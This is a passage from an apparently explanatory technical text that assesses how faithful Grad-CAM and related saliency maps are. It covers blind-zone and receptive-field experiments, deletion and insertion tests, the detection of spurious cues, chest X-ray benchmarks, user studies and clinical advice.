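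Their study of how people see the maps is more informative. Workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs without knowing which method produced each map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80 percent of the answers favored Grad-CAM on focus and 13 percent favored HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8 percent against HiResCAM's 29.1 percent on the ResNet, and 29.4 percent against 28.9 percent on the DenseNet.

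On these networks, averaging the gradients spreads the highlight over more of the object than the network used. That may help someone who wants a rough outline, but can also give a false impression that the network recognized the whole object. The highlight can also spread to unrelated parts of the body in medical images. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which HiResCAM marked the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the wrong organ.

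### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the maps on a network that cannot use part of its input image. They removed the last max pooling step from VGG-16, so that the first fully connected layer receives 14 by 14 feature maps. They fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of each map at zero and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 percent of the image, cannot affect any class score.

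The network still classified well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5 percent and a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 percent, compared with 71.5 and 90.4 percent for the same design without the block. (A figure caption in the paper swaps the two networks' accuracies, but the text is correct.) Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss was small because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the center.

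They made two sets of 100 images, one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. In the first set, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 rows from another photograph of the same kind of animal. For the second set, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the result so that one of them lay mostly in the blind zone. They then measured how much of each enlarged map $L$ fell in that zone:

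$$\mu=\frac{\lVert L_{\text{blind}}\rVert_2}{\lVert L\rVert_2}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values, so a map with the same value everywhere would score 49 percent instead of 24. The table gives the averages in percent. Opti-CAM and Eigen-CAM are new here. Opti-CAM finds its channel weights by optimization, and Eigen-CAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps without reference to a class.

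| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method with a single weight per channel marks the blind zone, including those that don't use gradients. The second animal activates the same channels as the first, and each channel's weight applies to both. Most of these methods still score well below a uniform map, so they favor the visible part. A short version from 2025, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, has the same results.

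HiResCAM's score of zero follows from the design of the experiment, since the gradient at every blocked position is zero. It doesn't show that HiResCAM is correct in the rest of the image, and the proof doesn't apply because this network has several fully connected layers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also chose the images to bring out the error. An ordinary photograph seldom has a second animal of the same kind at the bottom, and a network trained in the usual way has no strict blind zone. The experiment shows that a CAM-type map can highlight an object that had no influence on an accurate network, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers did not design their network to defeat a particular method, though they note that someone can also deliberately alter a model so that its maps mislead.

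*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* also contains a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear weights for the lower half of the image are zero, and all other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If the convolutional layer has $V>20$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at each position is at least

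$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $m$ is the patch of the image that the filters see at that position, $h$ by $w$ is the size of the feature maps, and $h'$ by $w'$ is their size after pooling. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that cannot affect the score.

The theorem applies only to networks that have not been trained. With random weights, the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU removes only the negative values, so the average of the resulting values has to be positive. This does not imply that Grad-CAM marks the unused half in every random network. The evidence that the error persists after training comes from the experiment.

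Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the restriction to one linear layer by noting that most designs since ResNet have only one. But ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, which gives every position in the map the same weight, so this kind of blind zone cannot arise in ResNet without a change to its design.

DiFull, an earlier test from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), relies on the same principle. It arranges images of several classes in a grid and controls which of them can influence the class score, so the regions that cannot have mattered are known with certainty. In the usual grid test, the whole input can influence the score, so a highlight on the "wrong" image might be correct.

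### A cell is not a patch of pixels

HiResCAM makes the opposite error in the blind-zone experiment, never marking 37 percent of the image that can affect the score. Its enlarged map is blank over 61 percent of the image, but only 24 percent has no influence. This happens because the enlargement step treats each cell of the coarse map as if it represented only the pixels directly beneath it.

The receptive field of a cell is much larger than that. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ that move $s_l$ positions at a time, a cell in layer $L$ can draw on a square of pixels with side

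$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Each layer's step size multiplies the reach of all later filters. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide, while the cells are only 16 pixels apart, so each cell can draw on about 150 times the area it covers in the enlarged map. The receptive fields of two neighboring cells share 92 percent of their pixels, ignoring any parts beyond the edge of the image.

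Both errors in the blind-zone experiment follow from these numbers. The fifth row of cells, the lowest that the network can use, lines up with pixel rows 65 to 80, but its receptive fields reach down to row 170. Only the 54 rows below that are invisible to the network. Interpolation fades the HiResCAM map to zero by about row 88, so the map is blank from there to row 170 even though those pixels can change the score.

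The mismatch grows with depth. Araujo and colleagues list receptive fields of 483 pixels for the final feature maps of ResNet-50 and 1,311 for those of Inception v3, both wider than the images these networks usually receive. In principle, a cell in the corner of such a feature map can respond to something in the opposite corner of the image.

Enlarged maps still often highlight the right object, because the pixels near the center of a receptive field usually have the most influence. But the center does not always have the most influence. *FAME* (2026) traced cells in face recognition networks back to the image and found that the cells of a 34-layer network depended on fairly fixed local areas. In networks of 50 and 101 layers, cells at the top of the grid depended on the center of the face.

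The shape of the receptive field can also show up in the map. DeepLab, a segmentation network, uses filters with gaps between their weights, so its receptive fields have a checkerboard pattern. Mucsányi and colleagues report that CAM maps from DeepLab also show a checkerboard, even when the image has an object in only one place.

Papers still describe the cells of a map as patches of the input. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, write that each cell of their 14-by-14 maps corresponds to a 16-by-16 patch. Sixteen pixels is the spacing between cells. They are right that such a map can't resolve the edge of a finger, but a highlighted cell may also reflect something outside its 16-by-16 square.

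### Agreement with occlusion

Changing the pixels and rerunning the whole network requires no assumption about which pixels a cell corresponds to. Selvaraju and colleagues used one form of this test, occlusion, as their reference for faithfulness. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, recorded the change in the score, and computed the rank correlation between the resulting occlusion map and each method's map.

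| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. Its maps correlate better with occlusion maps than theirs do, which supports this conclusion, but all the correlations are low. A rank correlation of 0.254 means that one ranking accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in the other. Guided Grad-CAM's correlation is only 0.007 higher than Grad-CAM's, so the added pixel detail barely improved the match with occlusion. The figure for CAM is not strictly comparable, because CAM requires modifying a network like VGG-16.

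Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for a high score, covering one barely lowers the score. Occlusion then assigns little importance to either dog, although the network may have used both. The correlation also gives as much weight to the order of background regions as to the order of regions on the object. Where covering a region changes almost nothing, that order is close to arbitrary.

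### Deletion and insertion

Occlusion covers one place at a time, whereas deletion and insertion, two widely used tests, alter more and more of the image in the order given by a map. The deletion test has four steps.

1. Rank the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Replace a small share of the highest-ranked pixels with a filler, such as black, the average color or a blurred copy of the image.
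3. Run the altered image through the network and record the probability of the class.
4. Continue down the ranking until only filler is left, then compute the area under the curve of probability against the share replaced.

Insertion starts from the filler and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If $x^{-t}$ is the image with the top share $t$ replaced, and $x^{+t}$ is the filler with the top share $t$ restored, the two areas are

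$$D=\int_0^1 P_c(x^{-t})\,dt,\qquad I=\int_0^1 P_c(x^{+t})\,dt$$

A good map should have a low $D$, because the class disappears quickly, and a high $I$, because it returns quickly.

The example with two corners shows how much we can miss when the result is good. Suppose each cell responds only to its own quarter of the image, and we delete one quarter at a time. For simplicity, the table uses the class score instead of the probability.

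| Order of deletion | Score before and after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top left first | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| Bottom right, then top left | 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3.2 |
| Random order, on average | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 4.0 |

HiResCAM ranks the top left first. Grad-CAM ranks the two active corners equally, so its average is 1.6 or 3.2 depending on how the tie is broken, and the mean of the two is 2.4. This is much better than random, although half of the highlight lies on a corner that the network did not use.

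Ahmed and Syfullah used both tests on a small network that recognizes hand signs for the Bangla alphabet. Over 200 test images, the deletion area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.211 for a random order. The insertion areas were 0.888, 0.774 and 0.605, respectively. Ahmed and Syfullah take these results as confirmation that the network relied on the highlighted region. The results show that the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highly matter more than pixels chosen at random. But any map that marked the hand would probably beat a random order, so an outline of the hand would have been a more demanding comparison.

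Removing pixels in random order gave an area of 0.211, the same as if the network had recognized the sign perfectly until about a fifth of the pixels were gone and then failed completely. A person could still read a hand sign with a fifth of its pixels missing at random, so part of the fall in probability may come from the strange appearance of the altered images rather than from the loss of evidence.

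With a random pixel order, deletion and insertion produce the same kinds of image, mixtures of original pixels and filler. If both tests used the same filler, the areas under their curves should be about equal, but they were 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion. Although the paper mentions only a blurred filler, this gap suggests that the deletion test used a different one.

### What the filler does to the result

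A network trained on photographs has never had to classify images full of black dots or blurred patches, so its output for them may reveal little about how it handles a normal photograph. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test with different fillers on a ResNet-50, using more than 15 mapping methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one filler to another, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a filler that favored it.

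The problem arises even in a linear model, where the score is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. If a bright pixel has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.2, and a dim pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 1, setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, so the bright pixel matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score in proportion to the weights, so the dim pixel matters five times as much. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods for deletion with a zero filler, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the filler is uniform noise.

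The ranking from insertion was much more stable across 11 fillers, but Picard and colleagues don't regard this as a reason to trust it. Insertion begins with an image made only of filler, and about 80 percent of its score came from images very unlike the training data, whereas about 80 percent of the deletion score came from images that still resembled that data. A method can do well on insertion by quickly restoring something that looks like a photograph.

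A filler should remove the evidence without making the image strange, and none of the common fillers did both. With most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the whole image was filler. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate filler image for each network, designed to bring the activations just before the output layer to zero. It balances the two goals better than the other fillers they tested, but the results then depend on an artificial image that differs between networks.

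Another response, called ROAR, removes the highlighted pixels and retrains the network on the altered images, so that they no longer differ from its training data. But retraining produces a different network, which may still classify well without those pixels because it has learned to use evidence that the original network did not use.

### Tests that rank the same maps differently

Even with a perfect filler, two tests of faithfulness could disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures resemble single steps of insertion and deletion. For a highlighted region $R$ of an image $x$, they are

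$$\text{sufficiency}=P_c(x)-P_c(R\text{ alone}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=P_c(x)-P_c(x\text{ without }R)$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the region alone supports the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because removing the region weakens the prediction. The third measure, infidelity, is the error in using the map's values to predict how the score changes when the input changes.

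In this example, a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog" for a photograph of two dogs on a lawn. One map marks the left dog and another marks the lawn. The invented numbers below show how the measures can conflict.

| Highlighted region | Probability from the region alone | Probability without the region | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
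| Lawn | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first map is better by sufficiency because one dog is enough for the prediction. The second is better by comprehensiveness, since nothing makes up for removing the lawn, while the other dog makes up for removing the first. The two measures test different claims about the network, so neither is mistaken.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" does not determine such choices, and that they have to be made according to the purpose of the explanation. Restoring only the highlighted region tests whether a dog alone would have been enough, while removing the lawn and leaving the dogs in place tests whether the lawn was necessary.

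## Using the maps to find faults in a model

When a developer suspects that a network relies on the wrong evidence, even a rough map can suggest where to look, as long as the developer then tests the suspicion in some other way. The best-known example, from the Grad-CAM paper, is a classifier that had learned a gender stereotype from its training photographs.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

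Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant photographs for each class from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other photographs from the same search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82 percent.

The Grad-CAM maps centered on people's faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. Its mistakes also suggested this, since it had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The search results were heavily skewed, with men in 78 percent of the photographs of doctors and women in 93 percent of those of nurses.

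With those proportions, a rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse is right 85.5 percent of the time, so a network could do well in training by relying on gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, the same rule would be right only half the time. If the test set was close to balanced, a network with 82 percent accuracy must have used other evidence as well.

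Selvaraju and colleagues then added male nurses and female doctors to the training photographs, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90 percent accurate on a more balanced test set. In the example photographs, its maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms. Both networks classified one of the nurses correctly, so the difference between them was visible only in the maps, which marked the face for the first network and the sleeves for the second.

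Here the maps provided a fairly loose hypothesis, because a face also shows age, expression and whether someone wears glasses. The count of training photographs and the direction of the mistakes were needed to single out gender. Sorting the mistakes by gender could have revealed the fault without a map, but someone would have had to think of gender first.

The retraining showed that changing the data helped, but it did not isolate gender as the cause, because the new photographs may also have brought in different uniforms, poses or hospitals. A second retraining, with equally many new photographs but the old proportions of men and women, would have separated the effect of gender balance from the effect of these other changes. Selvaraju and colleagues also do not report accuracy separately for men and women, or the size of the test set. On 100 test images, a gain of eight points would be about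 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance, while on 1,000 images it would be more than five standard errors.

### What a highlighted region leaves open

Software rescales a map before coloring it, so a map that peaks at 8 and one that peaks at 0.008 can look identical. This can hide a large drop in a class's probability. The alteration that made VGG-16 classify the photograph as an airliner lowered the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.1 to $6.5\times10^{-17}$, but the Grad-CAM map still located the cat.

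Selvaraju and colleagues credit this to robustness against adversarial noise, meaning small changes designed to fool a network. For anyone investigating an error, it is safer to read the map as showing where the evidence for a cat lies, not whether there was enough of it to matter. With "airliner" at a probability above 0.9999, its class score must have been about 37 higher than the score for "tiger cat":

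$$S_{\text{airliner}}-S_{\text{cat}}=\ln\frac{P_{\text{airliner}}}{P_{\text{cat}}}\approx\ln\frac{1}{6.5\times10^{-17}}\approx 37$$

The cat's heatmap does not show that gap but is compatible with it, since the feature maps may still have responded to the cat while the noise raised the airliner score far above the cat's. Finding out what went wrong would require the map for "airliner" and the scores themselves, but the published example has maps only for the cat and the dog.

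The marked location also gives little indication of which feature mattered. If a map marks part of a lung, the network may have responded to a tumor, a tube lying across the lung, or the contrast of a particular scanner. Pixel detail from guided backpropagation does not show which one it was, for the reasons given earlier.

Finally, a network's reasoning can be faulty even when its map highlights a sensible location. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes a controlled counterexample in which networks had well-concentrated CAM maps but still depended strongly on the background. An odd map is also uncertain evidence of a faulty network, as the experiments with unused image regions showed.

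Maps of a model's mistakes need particularly careful interpretation. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to examine photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, mapping both the correct and predicted classes. They traced some failures to ambiguities in ImageNet and concluded that seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations. But after rescaling, any map that isn't completely blank has a bright spot somewhere, and a person looking there for a resemblance to the wrong class will often find one.

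### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

In the doctor and nurse case, the suspicious region was easy to recognize. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether maps help when the developer doesn't know what to look for. Its motivating example is an engineer who receives a network that relies on a hospital tag in the X-ray to detect knee arthritis.

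They planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds. To confirm that a network had learned a cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85 percent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every cue and class.

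The study made its maps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but did not include Grad-CAM. The table gives average SSIM values for the hospital tag in the hand X-rays. A good method should score high in the first column and low in the third.

| Method | Faulty network's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone | Faulty and normal networks' maps of the same untagged image | Normal network's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone |
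|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it (first column), but they also resemble the tag when the network does not use it (third column). For the input gradient the two values are 0.65 and 0.56, so a highlighted tag is only weak evidence that the model is faulty.

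The middle column represents the case where a developer has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation gives such similar maps for the two networks that the developer would probably miss the fault. The other methods have lower values, but two normal networks might differ as much, and SSIM tends to be low for noisy maps anyway, so the fault might not be obvious with these methods either. For the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even on images that had the blur.

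Adebayo and colleagues followed this with a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned that the network might rely on a spurious cue. For the faulty network, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only median below 3 was 2, among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

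*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective at revealing unknown cues. It proposes a different measure of this effectiveness that can be compared across types of explanation.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a smaller test that does include Grad-CAM. A network learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". On images with the square, the Grad-CAM map peaked on the square 100 percent of the time, and a pixel-level saliency map did so 96 percent of the time. On images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92 percent of the time, and the saliency map 56 percent.

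The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favor, because the maps would expose the shortcut even if nobody had a marked image to test. That is a fair argument for using the maps in debugging, but the highlight is misleading as an explanation of any one unmarked image, since there was no square in it. The square was also always in the same place, and a tag that moved around would probably not leave such a consistent trace on unmarked images.

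Some cues have no visible form. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group on networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The networks exploited sex and race through features that meant nothing to a human viewer. The researchers found this by measuring how closely the maps for the disease aligned with maps for sex and race. Comparing maps statistically can therefore help detect a hidden cue, but researchers must first guess which attribute to compare.

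### Chest X-rays

Medicine provides the largest tests of whether the maps mark what an expert would mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how well experts agree. The researchers scored the overlap between outlines and the hit rate in the pointing game, for which the second group also marked one point per finding.

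Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best among the methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6 percent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4 percent lower. The size of the hit-rate gap is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.0 to 43.2 percent. On lung lesions, the hit rate was 65.9 percent lower. Results were worst for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect the coarse grid is the cause, since the software enlarged a map of 14 by 14 positions to an image about 2,000 pixels wide, making each position about 140 pixels across.

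However, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference significantly more than the second group of radiologists did for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid. Localization also tended to improve with the network's confidence, but the rank correlation across all findings was only 0.285.

Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why these scores are hard to interpret. The network detected them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the peak of the map lay on a device only 35.7 percent of the time. The map may have been too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may have learned what patients with tubes tend to look like. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor score could mean either that the network is faulty and the map shows this accurately, or that the network is sound and the map is inaccurate. In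 the second case, someone who trusted the map would reject a good network.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used a simpler comparison whose result is harder to dismiss. They averaged all the expert outlines in the training and validation images into one fixed map, which is the same whatever the patient's X-ray shows. The table shows how well this map and others picked out the right pixels on an Inception v3, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

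| Map | Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average of expert outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the fixed map. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored higher than every method except XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image. So a doctor who already knows where these conditions usually appear would learn little about their location from a Grad-CAM map. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for detection or segmentation whenever the goal is to locate an abnormality.

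They also ran the weight randomization test, with a more careful standard than the 2018 study. A method passed if its maps before and after randomization were less similar to each other than the maps of randomly paired images. Once every layer was randomized, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed, but XRAI, the best method at localization, failed. The results for the two guided methods fit the correction by Sixt and colleagues.

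Another test compared maps from two separately trained copies of the same network. On the pneumothorax images, the SSIM between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps stayed below 0.5. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence, so this difference isn't necessarily an error. But a map applies only to the trained network that produced it, so developers must check the maps again after retraining.

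Recent work has not overturned these results, though individual studies report better ones. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions by *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and found that the highlight corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality in 95. They also saw attention to visible artifacts in 9, a problem that an accuracy figure wouldn't reveal. The review left out wrong predictions, where such warnings would matter most, and the study describes Grad-CAM as coarse localization only.

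### Whether maps help people judge a prediction

A map that localizes poorly could still help a person decide whether to accept an answer. The trust study in the Grad-CAM paper could not test this because every prediction in it was correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, mixed correct predictions, ordinary mistakes and adversarial images in equal numbers. They asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject the label that a ResNet-34 gave each image. All participants saw the image, the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one type of visual aid. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

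| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the set of pixels that gives the class the highest confidence. The map of the most prominent object comes from a separate model and does not depend on the classifier.

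Grad-CAM improved users' accuracy on ImageNet by 0.14 points, which is negligible when individual users differed by about 8 points. It did no better than the map that didn't depend on the classifier. The likely reason is that Grad-CAM often marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong, so the highlight does little to help a viewer judge the label. On dog breeds, no visual aid helped, probably because most people can't tell the breeds apart even when they know where to look.

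Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. People were right 84.8 percent of the time with confidence scores alone, and heatmaps added roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. But this range again includes the map of the most prominent object, so the gain doesn't show that people learned anything about the network.

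Even experts did worse with Grad-CAM maps than with similar training images. Five machine learning researchers who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 percent of the time, and six who saw similar training images were right 76.7 percent of the time, though the groups are too small for a firm conclusion. In the main study, a Grad-CAM map's localization score on ImageNet was only weakly correlated (0.15 to 0.22) with whether its users decided correctly.

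*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested nearly 1,000 people with Grad-CAM and three networks that have explanations built into their design. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. These figures summarize the whole study, not Grad-CAM alone, but maps for competing classes often overlap heavily, which would make the second task hard with Grad-CAM in particular.

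Participants still liked having explanations and would have switched to a network without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percent more accurate. So even explanations that don't help people catch errors can persuade them to accept a less accurate network.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Familiarity could explain part of both changes, because they had already seen every scan once. A map that marks a suspected tumor also reveals the network's answer, which could help a radiologist even if the map were crude. A fairer trial would vary whether radiologists read with or without maps first, and would give the comparison group the network's prediction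 without the map.

### Current advice

Grad-CAM remains popular. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 31 of 127 studies used it, far more than used any other explanation method. It takes little compute, needs no retraining and can tell different objects apart. These qualities make it useful for generating hypotheses, where a false lead wastes an afternoon of testing. They matter much less when a doctor must decide about one patient, and a plausible but wrong map may be worse than none. Saporta and colleagues accept that such maps have helped people develop and understand models, but consider them too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

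Recommendations for pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, are similar. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a survey of more than 100 studies, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) recommend Grad-CAM for a preliminary check that a network responds to tissue and not to pen marks or folds in the sample. They recommend altering a region and measuring the effect before claiming that the region drove the prediction. The alteration should look like something that occurs in real slides, such as a slight blur or a patch of neighboring tissue, because a black square introduces a new artifact.

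Innani and colleagues advise reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map together, and describing where the two disagree. They propose that regulators expect more evidence for riskier uses. A heatmap may be enough for sorting slides before a pathologist reads them. Moderate-risk uses should come with numerical tests of faithfulness, and high-risk uses with several methods and checks across hospitals. They note that neither American nor European device rules currently specify what evidence a developer must supply about a model's explanations.

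Experts disagree about whether such evidence should be compulsory. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that treated performance and generalizability as essential but explainability only as recommended. On that view, a tool that has performed well in clinical trials doesn't need a heatmap. Innani and colleagues take a middle position and value explanations most in early adoption and high-stakes decisions. The user studies above support the panel's priorities, at least for heatmaps, because good trial results protect patients even if nobody can read the maps correctly.

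### Checking a suspicion

When a map suggests that a model has a fault, the suspicion needs a test that could prove it wrong. A test of the doctor and nurse classifier could go as follows.

1. **Name the feature, not just the place.** "The network uses the face" is too vague to test. "Long hair raises the score for nurse" predicts what should happen when the hair changes.
2. **Edit the image.** Change the hair in many photographs, leave everything else alone, and record the change in both class scores. Make an equally large edit elsewhere, such as to the wall behind the person, as a control. For a cue that one can paste in, such as a hospital tag, count how often adding it switches the prediction, as Adebayo and colleagues did. If it switches 180 of 200 images, the network clearly depends on the tag.
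3. **Change the data.** Balance men and women within each class, keep the class sizes fixed, and retrain more than once. Retrain a comparison network with as many new photographs but the old proportions.
4. **Retest on new images from another source.** Report accuracy separately for male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. An overall gain can hide a group for which the network got worse.

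Realistic edits are difficult to make in medical images, where few people can judge whether the result is plausible. *RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to modify chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts. The paper notes that heatmaps have revealed visible shortcuts, but only after experts reviewed many heatmaps by hand. A generator may alter more than the user asked for, so a radiologist should check a sample of the edited images before anyone attributes a change in the score to the intended edit.
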